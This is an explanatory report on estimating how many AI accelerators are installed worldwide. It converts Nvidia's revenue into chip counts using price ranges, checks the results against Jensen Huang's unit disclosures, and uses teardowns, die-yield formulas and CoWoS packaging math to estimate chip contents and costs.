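# Estimating how many AI accelerators are installed worldwide from revenue, shipment and supply-chain data

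## What is counted, and the steps from factory to data center

An AI accelerator is a data-center chip designed mainly for AI computation, which consists of huge numbers of multiplications and additions that can run in parallel. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). AMD competes with Nvidia through its Instinct series, Google designs the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and Amazon designs Trainium and Inferentia. The main Chinese designers are Huawei, which designs the Ascend chips, and the much smaller Cambricon. TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the world's accelerators. Cambricon uses the Chinese foundry SMIC, and Huawei has relied on a separate manufacturing chain since US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

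Nobody publishes a count of these chips. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organization that maintains an open database of chip sales. According to its *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five largest designers (all of those above except Cambricon) had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of those chips but over 66% of their computing capacity, so its share depends on the unit used. Anyone estimating the total must decide what counts as one chip and when a chip enters and leaves the count.

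### From wafer to retirement

Every accelerator starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon about 300 millimeters across on which the foundry builds circuits layer by layer. Each wafer yields dozens of usable dies, the rectangles of silicon that do the computing. TSMC does not disclose how many wafers it makes for each customer, but every quarter it publishes the share of its wafer revenue that comes from each manufacturing generation. In the last quarter of 2025, 28% came from 3-nanometer chips. That revenue includes phone and laptop processors, so it can only be used to set an upper limit on the number of accelerators. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components assumes that TSMC finishes the wafer about ten weeks before the designer sells the accelerator.

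Packaging starts roughly two weeks later. In TSMC's CoWoS process, the die and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit side by side on a thin piece of silicon called an interposer, which carries signals between them. Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, call the result a package, meaning one finished chip that may contain many pieces of silicon. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so the available figures come from industry analysts. The memory makers SK Hynix and Micron disclose some of their HBM revenue, though not consistently. Nvidia's balance sheet is another source of data, because it splits inventory into raw materials, work in process and finished goods. In January 2026 these totaled $21.4 billion, valued at production cost and covering all of Nvidia's products.

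The package then goes onto a circuit board and into a server. Nvidia sells some complete servers, but other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro, assemble or sell most. These firms report their sales, and customs offices record the servers that cross a border. Both sources usually give the monetary value of the servers rather than the number of chips in them.

Nvidia's revenue is the best record in the sequence, but Nvidia books a sale when the goods pass to its customer, which may be a server manufacturer rather than the company that will run the chips. A chip can therefore count as sold before anyone has built the server around it. The accounts also lag behind shipments. By the autumn of 2026 Nvidia had begun shipping its new Rubin generation, but Epoch AI noted that Nvidia's latest accounts, to the end of July, contained no Rubin sales, so a revenue-based count of Rubin chips was still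 zero. Chips that a company designs for itself are harder to trace through accounts. Google buys its TPUs from the chip firm Broadcom, whose quarterly results combine them with other custom chips and networking parts. Amazon mostly rents out its Trainium chips through its cloud business, so its accounts show no chip sales.

A delivered server may still have to wait for a rack, cooling or a power connection. Evidence that servers have been installed and powered on comes from the physical sites, and Epoch AI follows large ones through satellite images and building permits. Operators also make announcements, but their wording can be ambiguous. In February 2026 Amazon reported "1.4 million chips landed" for Trainium2, which could mean delivered or operating, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales database notes.

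Counting running chips site by site misses most of them. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026*, an investor's tally of publicly known clusters, lists 460,904 deployed GPUs of Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and its relatives). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put Hopper sales outside China at 4 million by October 2025, so the tally covers only about one chip in nine.

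Retirement leaves the least evidence of any step, because owners rarely announce that they have taken chips out of service. Their annual reports state the number of years over which they depreciate servers, but that is an accounting assumption, and a chip can run longer or fail sooner.

### The accounting equation

Since sales leave the best records, estimators work forward from them. They take each past year's shipments, keep the share that has survived to its present age, add up the survivors and subtract the chips that nobody has switched on yet:

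*installed stock = sum over ages of (past shipments × share surviving to that age) − deployment backlog*

Suppose an industry ships 1 million accelerators in its first year, 2 million in its second and 4 million in its third. Suppose also that 98% of chips are still usable one year after their delivery year and 90% two years after it.

| Year shipped | Chips shipped | Age at end of year 3 | Share surviving | Survivors |
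|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 90% | 900,000 |
| 2 | 2,000,000 | 1 | 98% | 1,960,000 |
| 3 | 4,000,000 | 0 | 100% | 4,000,000 |
| Total | 7,000,000 | | | 6,860,000 |

If a chip typically waits three months between delivery and power-on, and deliveries ran evenly through year 3, the last quarter's 1 million chips are still in crates or unpowered racks. The installed stock is then 5.86 million, 16% below cumulative shipments. Retirements account for 140,000 chips of the difference, and the rest is backlog.

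That imbalance comes from growth. When shipments double every year, most chips are too new to have failed, and many are not yet running. If the industry had shipped the same 7 million chips evenly over three years, retirements would have doubled to 280,000 and the backlog would have shrunk to about 580,000.

The ages above are counted from delivery. If the failure data start at power-on, the estimator has to shift the survival curve later by the time chips wait between delivery and power-on. Otherwise, the formula will count some chips as retired before they have ever run.

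Epoch AI's database counts chips that are delivered and ready to install, whether or not they are online. It does not subtract retired chips, reasoning that growth makes retirements minor. The growth figures support this for computing power. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate had always held, chips from the latest two years would make up 1 − 1/2.5², or 84%, of all the capacity ever shipped, and scrapping half of everything older would lower the total by only 8%. Growth does not shrink the share of chips waiting to come online in the same way, so a count of deliveries can estimate existing capacity quite well and still overstate how much is running.

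### Dies, packages and H100-equivalents

Counting dies and counting packages once gave nearly the same number of accelerators. Nvidia's H100 and H200 each contain one logic die, according to the think tank IFP. The next generation, Blackwell, has two large dies in its flagship package, so counting by die gives twice as many accelerators as counting by package. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang counted by die when he described 3 million Blackwell packages as 6 million "GPUs". This report counts each package as one accelerator.

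Packages still differ widely in computing power, so many estimates convert them into H100-equivalents. The conversion uses the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second. This figure is for "dense" arithmetic, so it excludes the higher rates that makers advertise for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's rating as 1,979 trillion operations per second. The estimator divides another chip's rating by that number and multiplies the result by the quantity shipped. Google's TPU v7 has a ratio of about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s.

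The choice of unit can change both how companies compare and how fast shipments appear to grow. Epoch AI estimates that in the first quarter of 2024, Google received about 500,000 TPUs while Nvidia shipped 550,000 H100s and H200s. The TPUs amounted to only 121,000 H100-equivalents, because most were a small, cheap model with a fifth of an H100's computing power. Josh You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that TPU shipments rose about 65% from the previous quarter to roughly 800,000 chips in the third quarter of 2026, while their total computing power doubled.

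A wrong assumption about which chip models were bought can distort an estimate of computing power much more than a chip count. When Epoch AI revised its assumptions about which TPU models Google had been buying, its estimate of TPU computing power rose by 36%, but its chip count rose by only about 5% (*Changelog*, January 2026).

These choices produce five different headline figures for the toy example. Suppose each year-1 chip is worth 0.3 of an H100 (about right for the older A100), the year-2 chips are H100s, and each year-3 chip contains two dies and is worth 2.5 H100s (roughly a Blackwell).

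| What the headline counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Packages installed | 5.86 million |
| Packages shipped | 7.0 million |
| H100-equivalents installed | 9.73 million |
| Dies shipped | 11.0 million |
| H100-equivalents shipped | 12.3 million |

All five describe the same chips on the same day, yet the largest is more than twice the smallest. In real data, different quantities can sometimes look misleadingly alike. Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025 is about 20 million whether measured in chips or in H100-equivalents. The match is a coincidence, because weak older chips and strong new ones happened to average out to about one H100 each.

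H100-equivalents are based on chips' rated specifications, and actual performance can be very different. When a model answers users, its speed is often limited by how fast the chip can fetch data from memory or exchange it with neighboring chips, and the operations rating leaves out both. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Jason Li (2026) built an index that includes them. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) applied the index to the sales data and found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Tests on particular systems show larger gaps. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, measured up to 65 times the performance of a well-tuned H100 system on Nvidia's GB300 racks, with both running 8-bit arithmetic, although the ratio of their rated specifications is only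 about 2.5 per chip. That is a best case on a task that suits the newer design, but it is still a good reason to treat H100-equivalents as a common unit for adding up chips and to be wary of using them to predict how much work those chips can do.

### What the major estimates leave out

Epoch AI's database covers the six designers named at the start of this section, from 2022 for Nvidia and from later dates for the others. It excludes consumer graphics cards, some of which run small AI models, as well as professional graphics cards and chips for cars. It also leaves out several data-center accelerators. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, most of them probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Microsoft has deployed some of its Maia chips but has disclosed little about them. Intel aimed to sell 200,000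 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025 but wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory in the middle of that year, so it probably fell short. The startups Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova publish too little data for anyone to count their chips.

Epoch AI judges that the omitted data-center chips together provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Their share of units could be larger, since many of them are weak. The judgment is based on limited company research and on supply-chain data. The supply-chain data are fairly persuasive, because Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and of HBM supply by value in 2025, which leaves little for anyone else. But that estimate rests partly on Epoch AI's own chip counts, so it is not a fully independent check. It also does not cover accelerators that use neither CoWoS nor HBM, such as Groq's, which keep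 their working memory on the die.

The 10% figure may also be becoming outdated. In September 2026, Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quoted Broadcom's chief executive as saying that custom chips for OpenAI and Meta were ramping up, and CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that OpenAI's first chip had begun shipping. A count that extends past mid-2026 needs separate lines for OpenAI's and Meta's chips.

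## Converting Nvidia's revenue into chip counts

Nvidia rarely announces how many chips it has sold, but it reports its data-center revenue every quarter. Anyone who knows roughly which models Nvidia sold, and at what prices, can convert that revenue into a chip count. Epoch AI has published the code for its version of this calculation.

### From revenue to units

The calculation starts with compute revenue, not total Data Center revenue, because the total includes sales of the switches and cables that link chips together and would inflate the chip count. Compute revenue also includes some software and rented cloud capacity. These came to about $2 billion of roughly $100 billion in 2024, so Epoch AI treats 95–99% of compute revenue as hardware. Excluding the cloud revenue misses hardly any chips, because Nvidia's cloud service mostly runs on chips that Nvidia has already sold to other companies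 and rents back.

The estimator then divides the hardware revenue among the chip models and divides each model's portion by its price:

*chips of one model = compute revenue × hardware share × model's share of hardware revenue ÷ average selling price*

Nvidia doesn't regularly break down its revenue by model, so estimates of each model's share come mostly from executives' remarks when presenting results. For the quarter ended January 2025, Nvidia reported $11 billion in Blackwell revenue. For the next quarter, it put Blackwell at "nearly 70%" of data-center compute revenue. By October 2025, the B300, an upgraded Blackwell with more memory than the original B200, had reached two-thirds of Blackwell revenue. These figures have different bases, and treating the B300's share of Blackwell revenue as its share of all compute revenue would overstate the number of B300s.

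Where Nvidia gives no breakdown by model, Epoch AI counts the H200 together with the H100, and the little-sold B100 together with the B200. It also assumes zero sales of the L40, a lower-grade data-center GPU, so it counts any L40 revenue as Hopper sales.

### One quarter worked in full

The quarter ended April 27, 2025 is a good example because Nvidia was selling three very different kinds of chip. Nvidia (2026) reported compute revenue of $60.4 billion for the same quarter a year later, up 77%, so the 2025 figure was about $34.1 billion. If 97% of that was hardware, about $33.1 billion has to be divided among the three kinds of chip.

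Blackwell's 70% comes to $23.2 billion, all of it for B200s, since the B300 started shipping only in the middle of the year. Another $4.6 billion came from Hopper chips for China, according to Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report that the company files with US regulators. These were H20s, a heavily weakened version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. The remaining $5.3 billion belongs to the H100 and H200. Dividing by Epoch AI's 2025 price ranges gives the chip counts:

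| Model | Revenue | Price range | Chips at the middle price | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | $23.2 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 622,000 | 551,000–702,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $5.3 billion | $22,000–30,000 | 207,000 | 177,000–242,000 |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $10,000–13,000 | 403,000 | 354,000–460,000 |
| Total | $33.1 billion | | 1.23 million | 1.08–1.40 million |

The middle price is the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the low and high prices. The lowest and highest totals require all three prices to be at the same end of their ranges, which is unlikely. Epoch AI instead uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws prices at random many times.

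The H20 brought in 14% of the revenue but made up a third of the chips. Dividing all $33.1 billion by the B200's price would give 889,000 chips, 28% too few. The product mix matters most when a cheap chip is selling well, which for Nvidia has usually meant a chip made for China. These China versions made up around 15% of the company's sales while it could legally export them.

The last step is to assign the chips to calendar quarters. Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January, so the April quarter ran from January 27 to April 27. Of its 91 days, 64 fell in the first calendar quarter. If shipments were even throughout the period, about 867,000 of the chips belong to the first calendar quarter and 366,000 to the second. This method works well enough for a total but can misplace individual models. For example, it puts about 120,000 H20s in April, even though the US government banned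 their export that month.

Quarters also vary in length. Nvidia's fiscal 2027 has 53 weeks, and the extra week falls in the fourth quarter, which ends in January 2027. Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in that quarter, up 12% from the quarter before (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, 2026). Because the quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, revenue per week would grow only about 4%.

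### What Nvidia earns per chip

Nvidia does not publish prices for its recent chips, and large buyers negotiate. Epoch AI therefore collects press reports and analysts' estimates and sets a range for each chip:

| Chip | Years | Price range | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
| H100 and H200 | 2022–2023 | $27,000–35,000 | $30,700 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | $28,300 |
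| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | $25,700 |
| H20 | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
| H20 | 2025 | $10,000–13,000 | $11,400 |
| B200 | 2024–2025 | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 |
| B300 | 2025 | $38,000–49,000 | $43,200 |

For the A100, the low end comes from CNBC and SemiAnalysis, which both put a single chip at about $10,000 or a little more. The high end allows for chips sold inside servers. Nvidia's eight-chip A100 server had a list price of $199,000 in 2020, or about $25,000 per chip, but that was before bulk discounts and included the server's other components.

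Reported prices for the H100 vary more. CNBC wrote in March 2024 that analysts generally put the price between $25,000 and $40,000, without distinguishing chips from servers. Six months later the Financial Times cited SemiAnalysis as saying Nvidia was selling H100s for $20,000 to $23,000 after recent price cuts. Epoch AI's range for 2024 is higher than SemiAnalysis's, partly because the H200 had come on sale by then. The H200 has 61 gigabytes more memory than the H100, which costs Nvidia roughly $1,000. If Nvidia earns its usual gross margin of about 75% on the extra memory, the chip's price rises by around $4,000.

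H20 prices are easier to estimate. In February 2024, Reuters reported prices of $12,000 to $15,000 per card. A year later it cited analysts who estimated that Nvidia had shipped about a million H20s in 2024 for more than $12 billion, which fits the low end of that range.

The revenue in the formula includes whatever else Nvidia sold as compute besides the chips, so the divisor has to be Nvidia's compute revenue per chip shipped. This figure can be higher than the price of a bare chip and lower than what a data-center owner pays per chip for a finished system.

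### Servers, racks and networking

Nvidia sells some of its chips inside complete servers, and the server premium is the extra amount the buyer pays Nvidia for processors, power supplies and a chassis. In May 2023, SemiAnalysis estimated that the eight GPUs in an H100 server cost $195,000 and that the whole server cost about $270,000, or about $34,000 per GPU. The premium was therefore about 38% of the GPU cost, including some networking parts.

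Other firms assemble or sell most H100 servers, and buy many of the parts other than GPUs from suppliers other than Nvidia. One 2023 article that Epoch AI cites attributes only 20% of Nvidia's data-center revenue to complete H100 servers. With a 38% premium, about 28% of a server's price covers things other than GPUs, which amounts to between 5% and 6% of data-center revenue. Dividing revenue by the bare chip price therefore overcounts chips by about 6%, compared with more than a third if Nvidia had sold every H100 in a complete server. Epoch AI makes no separate correction for this and sets its price ranges wide enough to cover it.

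The premium is harder to handle for Blackwell because the usual product is a whole rack designed by Nvidia. The GB200 NVL72 holds 72 B200s and 36 of Nvidia's Grace CPUs. SemiAnalysis estimates its price at $3.2 million to $3.5 million depending on the buyer, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. HSBC analysts estimate $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU.

Part of that price counts as networking revenue. The 72 GPUs exchange data through NVLink, Nvidia's own connection system, and Nvidia has named the NVLink equipment in these racks as one reason its networking revenue is growing. Networking made up 18% of Data Center revenue in the quarter that Epoch AI examined. That is a rough upper limit for the networking share of a rack, since Nvidia also sells a lot of equipment for connecting racks to each other. Taking 18% off SemiAnalysis's figures leaves $36,000 to $40,000 of compute revenue per GPU. When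 another company builds the rack, Nvidia receives no money for the ordinary parts, which lowers the figure further.

Other evidence suggests a similar or lower price. Jensen Huang said in March 2024 that a standalone B200 would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI estimates $25,000 to $32,000 based on production cost, but it trusts that method less because nobody outside Nvidia knows the margin on a particular chip. It settled on $35,000 to $40,000 and then widened the range to $33,000 to $42,000, which it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

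The B300's estimated price range is 10–20% higher than the B200's. HSBC estimates that a B300 rack costs $3 million, about 15% more than its estimate for the older rack, and Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million per rack. The B300 also has about 100 gigabytes more memory than the B200, which would add about $6,000 to its price at Nvidia's usual margin.

### Huang's disclosure as a test

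In late 2025 Huang gave outsiders a rare chance to check these estimates by disclosing unit figures. He said Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs for $100 billion and had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, or 3 million packages, through October. Both figures exclude China. For the same period, Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers, 7% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell packages, 15% too low. Its combined total of 6.84 million was 2% below Huang's 7 million.

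The Hopper result is weaker evidence than it appears. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a bug that had made its code use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing it pushed the H100 and H200 count above Huang's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the total almost back to where it had been. This was a sensible use of new information, but it meant the model's Hopper count was almost certain to be close to Huang's, so Blackwell is a better test.

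Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper chips, or roughly $30,000 each, while Huang's round numbers imply $25,000. Rounding could account for much of the gap. Server parts might explain some of it, although Huang's total should arguably include them too. L40 sales wrongly counted as Hopper revenue would have to be enormous to explain it, and one analyst forecast only $2 billion to $3 billion of L40 sales for 2023. Software revenue might also be larger than Epoch AI assumes, or more of the revenue might have come from the A100 and Blackwell.

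That last possibility would also raise the Blackwell count, but a rough calculation shows that it cannot close the Blackwell gap alone. Epoch AI's counts and middle prices imply Blackwell revenue of about $100 billion, or $39,400 per package. At that price, 3 million packages would have cost $118 billion. Nvidia's compute revenue from February to October 2025 was $111 billion. Adding the $11 billion of Blackwell sales from the quarter before, then subtracting the H20s and 3% for software and cloud, leaves about $114 billion. Blackwell revenue would therefore have fallen short of $118 billion even if Nvidia had sold no other Hoppers in those nine months, and it was still selling billions of dollars' worth.

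The average price was therefore probably lower than Epoch AI assumed. If its revenue split is right, Nvidia earned about $100 billion from 3 million packages, or $33,000 each, which is the bottom of Epoch AI's price range for the B200. Epoch AI suggests that Nvidia may have sold more standalone B200s and B100s, which cost less than the versions in racks, or that the price estimates may be too high. Huang's count might also have included some chips that Nvidia had shipped but not yet booked as revenue. Rounding is an unlikely explanation, because 2.54 million packages would have been about 5 million dies, and Huang said 6 million.

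Nvidia has since given more unit figures, but they are for individual customers and mostly cover future deliveries. Nvidia (2026) announced in February that Meta would deploy "millions" of Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. In Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in May, chief financial officer Colette Kress said that Amazon's cloud division would add more than 1 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs starting this year, and that a Google service could support up to 960,000 Rubins. None of these statements updates Huang's cumulative totals or specifies whether a "GPU" means a die or a package.

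### The reporting change of May 2026

Nvidia reported compute revenue separately until May 2026, when it began dividing its Data Center revenue by customer instead of by product. Its 10-Q now shows $37.9 billion from "Hyperscale", meaning public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and $37.4 billion from "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise". When asked about the change on the earnings call, Huang said Nvidia wanted investors to understand how varied its business had become. The new split can help trace where chips went, but it doesn't separate GPU revenue from revenue for networking equipment such as cables.

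Nvidia provided the old figures one more time in its May press release, which reported compute revenue of $60.4 billion and networking revenue of $14.8 billion "under the previous sub-markets". Kress repeated the rounded amounts on the call "for your models". The management discussion in the 10-Q lists networking products among the causes of growth but gives no dollar amounts for them. The filing also reports revenue of $74.6 billion for a segment called "Compute & Networking". An estimator could mistake this for compute revenue and overstate it by almost a quarter.

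Nvidia's August press release reported Data Center revenue of $89.0 billion (Nvidia, 2026) but does not list networking revenue separately. AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*, a summary of the November call, gives revenue for the two customer groups but not for networking. The first place to look for that figure is the written commentary Kress posts with each set of results. The 10-Q for the October quarter may also help, but it was late. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026) reports that Kress said on December 1 that the filing was nearly complete.

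Without a published split, the estimator has to guess the networking share from its history:

| Period | Data Center revenue | Compute revenue | Networking share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2022 – Jan 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion | 25% |
| Feb 2023 – Jan 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion | 18% |
| Feb 2024 – Jan 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion | 11% |
| Feb 2025 – Oct 2025 | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion | 16% |
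| Feb 2026 – Apr 2026 | $75.2 billion | $60.4 billion | 20% |

The latest figure for networking's share, with some allowance for further growth, is a better starting point than a long-run average. The share fell by more than half and then climbed again as Nvidia moved to selling racks. In the April 2026 quarter, networking revenue rose 35% from the previous quarter, while compute revenue rose 18%. Two more quarters at those rates would take networking to 24% of the total.

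### An estimate for the quarter ended October 25, 2026

Nvidia reported Data Center revenue of $107.6 billion for this quarter. If networking made up 18% to 25% of that, compute revenue was $81 billion to $88 billion. Each percentage point changes the chip count by about 25,000 Blackwells, so the missing split between compute and networking adds a real but tolerable error.

The next step is to subtract revenue from software, cloud and standalone CPUs, which Nvidia has started selling in large numbers. The Grace CPUs inside Blackwell racks need no deduction because the price per GPU already includes them. In May, Kress expected nearly $20 billion of CPU revenue for the year, which would be about 6% of compute revenue if it all came from separate sales. Some of it presumably comes from CPUs in racks, so a deduction of 3–10% for software, cloud and standalone CPUs together seems reasonable.

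Nvidia also recorded its first Rubin revenue that quarter. AlphaSense puts sales of Vera Rubin, which combines Rubin GPUs with Nvidia's new Vera CPUs, at nearly $20 billion. It lists another $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper sales to China. These were probably H200s, since the US government had begun licensing small shipments of that chip in February.

The remainder is mostly Blackwell, and by this time mostly the B300, whose growth Nvidia was already highlighting in the spring. The price evidence for it dates from 2025. Nvidia wrote in its May 10-Q that its prices generally do not follow short-term changes in cost, which is some reason to keep using the old price range, though this may not hold for much longer. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the fiscal year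 that starts in early 2027.

The three columns below combine the assumptions that produce the fewest chips, a middle set, and those that produce the most. The lowest Blackwell price is the $33,000 implied by Huang's disclosure. The Rubin prices are assumed rather than reported, and run from the bottom of the B300 range to twice its midpoint.

| | Fewest chips | Middle | Most chips |
|---|---|---|---|
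| Networking share of Data Center revenue | 25% | 21% | 18% |
| Software, cloud and standalone CPUs, share of compute | 10% | 6% | 3% |
| Accelerator revenue | $72.6 billion | $79.9 billion | $85.6 billion |
| Revenue per Rubin | $86,000 | $57,000 | $38,000 |
| Rubins | 233,000 | 351,000 | 526,000 |
| Revenue per H200 sold to China | $30,000 | $25,700 | $22,000 |
| H200s sold to China | 80,000 | 93,000 | 109,000 |
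| Revenue per Blackwell | $49,000 | $43,000 | $33,000 |
| Blackwells | 1,025,000 | 1,337,000 | 1,915,000 |
| Total packages | 1.34 million | 1.78 million | 2.55 million |

The outer columns are far apart because the assumptions in each one all push the total in the same direction. Most of the spread comes from the Blackwell price. Lowering only that price in the middle column, from $49,000 to $33,000, raises the total from about 1.6 million to 2.2 million. The Rubin price matters less because Rubin brought in only a quarter of the accelerator revenue. Whether the $20 billion includes the networking parts of the racks also makes little difference. If it does, there were fewer Rubins, but more of the compute revenue is left for Blackwell, and the total rises by only about 25,000.

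Huang's disclosure is a reason to expect a count above the middle column. The same kind of price estimate gave 15% too few Blackwells in 2025, and correcting for an error of that size would add about 240,000 chips, bringing the total to roughly 2 million. Nvidia also lists a cheaper Blackwell workstation-class card for servers among its data-center products, and including such cards would raise the number of units for the same revenue.

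The Groq 3 LPX, an accelerator built only for running models, also makes the calculation harder. Nvidia announced in August that it was in full production. Its sales presumably fall under Data Center revenue too, and the estimate above counts that revenue as Blackwell sales. To keep working as Nvidia's product range grows, the formula needs separate lines for the Groq chips and the standalone CPUs, each with its own price.

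## Using teardowns to work out what a chip contains and costs

The price per chip is the weakest input in the revenue method. An estimator can also calculate it by adding the maker's margin to the cost of making the chip. This requires knowing what the chip contains, and the best evidence comes from teardowns, in which a laboratory takes a finished chip apart and measures the pieces. The same measurements show how much wafer area, memory and packaging capacity each chip uses.

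### What a laboratory measures

The best-known teardown laboratory is TechInsights, a research firm in Ottawa. Its engineers removed the chip from a Supermicro server for *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis*. Judging by the contents list of an H100 report by Yole Group, a market research firm, a teardown usually involves disassembling the module, X-raying the package, cutting through it to see the layers, and examining each die. Markings on a die often identify its maker.

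To identify the manufacturing process, engineers measure features such as the spacing between transistor gates and compare them with those of a chip whose process they already know. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) did this for a Huawei phone processor made by SMIC in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* Its gate spacing was 57 nanometers, the same as in a MediaTek chip made on TSMC's N6 process. The paper was the first public report from SemiAnalysis's teardown laboratory, which was built to compete with TechInsights.

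TechInsights (2025) found that the B200 contains two logic dies made on a TSMC 4-nanometer process and eight HBM stacks from SK hynix. Each stack holds eight memory dies, so each die provides 3 of the chip's 192 gigabytes. The package was the first commercial product to use CoWoS-L, a version of TSMC's packaging that connects the dies through small silicon bridges instead of one large silicon interposer.

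An estimator mainly needs the number of logic dies, the area of each, the number of HBM stacks and the size of the interposer. Specification sheets don't always include these. TechInsights' *SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* describes a Hopper package with six 16-gigabyte stacks. The standard H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which is five stacks, and a filler die in the sixth position. Someone who worked from the memory capacity alone would get the memory right but underestimate the size of the interposer.

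### Dies per wafer and yield

A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is:

*dies per wafer ≈ π × (d ÷ 2)² ÷ A − π × d ÷ √(2 × A)*

Here *d* is the wafer's usable diameter and *A* is the die's area. The first term is the wafer's usable area divided by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim. Epoch AI treats the outer 3 millimeters of a 300-millimeter wafer as unusable, so *d* is 294 millimeters. For an H100-sized die of 814 mm², the first term is 83.4 and the second is 22.9, so about 60 whole dies fit.

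Drawing the rectangles on the circle is a useful check on the formula when dies are this large. If the die measures 26 by 31.3 millimeters, a centered grid holds 67 dies. Cerebras, which sells a rival kind of chip, puts the number at 72. The true number also depends on the width of the strips where the wafer is cut, which is one of the inputs to TechInsights' die calculator.

Some of these dies will have defects. The usual yield formula, which AnySilicon calls the negative-binomial model, is:

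*yield = (1 + D × A ÷ α)^−α*

*D* is the average number of defects per unit of area, and α describes how much the defects cluster. Clustering raises the yield because several defects in one die ruin only that die. Cerebras cites a reported density of about 0.001 defects per mm² for TSMC's 5-nanometer process, or 0.81 defects per H100-sized die. With α set at 3, the yield is 49%, so 29 of the 60 dies have no defects. The choice of α matters fairly little here, since setting it to 1 gives 55% and assuming no clustering gives 44%.

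But Nvidia can still sell an H100 die with a few faulty cores, because the design has 144 cores and the flagship version uses only 132. Epoch AI assumes that 50–85% of dies at advanced nodes are usable, with large dies toward the low end. At 60 to 67 dies per wafer, a million usable H100 dies would therefore take 18,000 to 33,000 wafers.

### Packages per CoWoS wafer

TSMC also does CoWoS packaging on 300-millimeter wafers, so the estimator can count packages the same way. Epoch AI works out the interposer size by laying out the logic dies and HBM stacks, allowing 11 by 11 millimeters for each stack.

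The H100's 26-millimeter-wide die sits between two columns of three stacks, which together measure 48 by 33 millimeters. Adding 2 millimeters to each dimension for gaps and margins gives a package of about 50 by 35 millimeters, and 28 of these fit on the wafer in a grid. The B200 has two dies side by side and four stacks along each edge, which comes to roughly 55 by 54 millimeters, so only 16 fit.

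The outer dimensions of the finished chip overstate how much of the CoWoS wafer it uses, because the interposer sits on a larger base that does not come from that wafer. TechInsights measured the Hopper package at 58.4 by 55.2 millimeters, almost twice the area of the interposer estimated above.

Packaging can fail too. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of packages succeed with the older CoWoS-S process used for Hopper, and 65–95% with the CoWoS-L process used for the B200. At success rates of 97% for the H100 and 80% for the B200, one packaging wafer produces about 27 H100s or 13 B200s. A factory that switched entirely from H100s to B200s would therefore ship about half as many chips from the same number of wafers.

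### A bill of materials for the B200

The table converts these counts into a cost, using Epoch AI's middle assumptions for wafer price, die yield and memory price, a packaging yield of 80%, and its $17,000 price for a CoWoS-L wafer. The last column comes from Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*.

| Part | Calculation | Result | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
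| Logic | 2 × $17,000 ÷ (61 dies × 60%) | $930 | $900 |
| HBM | 192 GB × $15 | $2,880 | $2,900 |
| Logic and HBM lost in failed packages | ($930 + $2,880) × (1 ÷ 80% − 1) | $950 | $1,000 |
| Packaging | $17,000 ÷ (16 packages × 80%) | $1,330 | $1,100 |
| Circuit board, power parts, assembly and testing | Remainder of Epoch AI's total | $500 | $500 |
| Total | | $6,590 | $6,400 |

The close match is not very surprising because most of the inputs are Epoch AI's own. The main exception is the packaging cost. Epoch AI calculated its figure by estimating Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging revenue and dividing that by 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell packages. Using its bill of materials to count Blackwells is therefore slightly circular, though a 10% error in the count would change the total cost by less than 2%.

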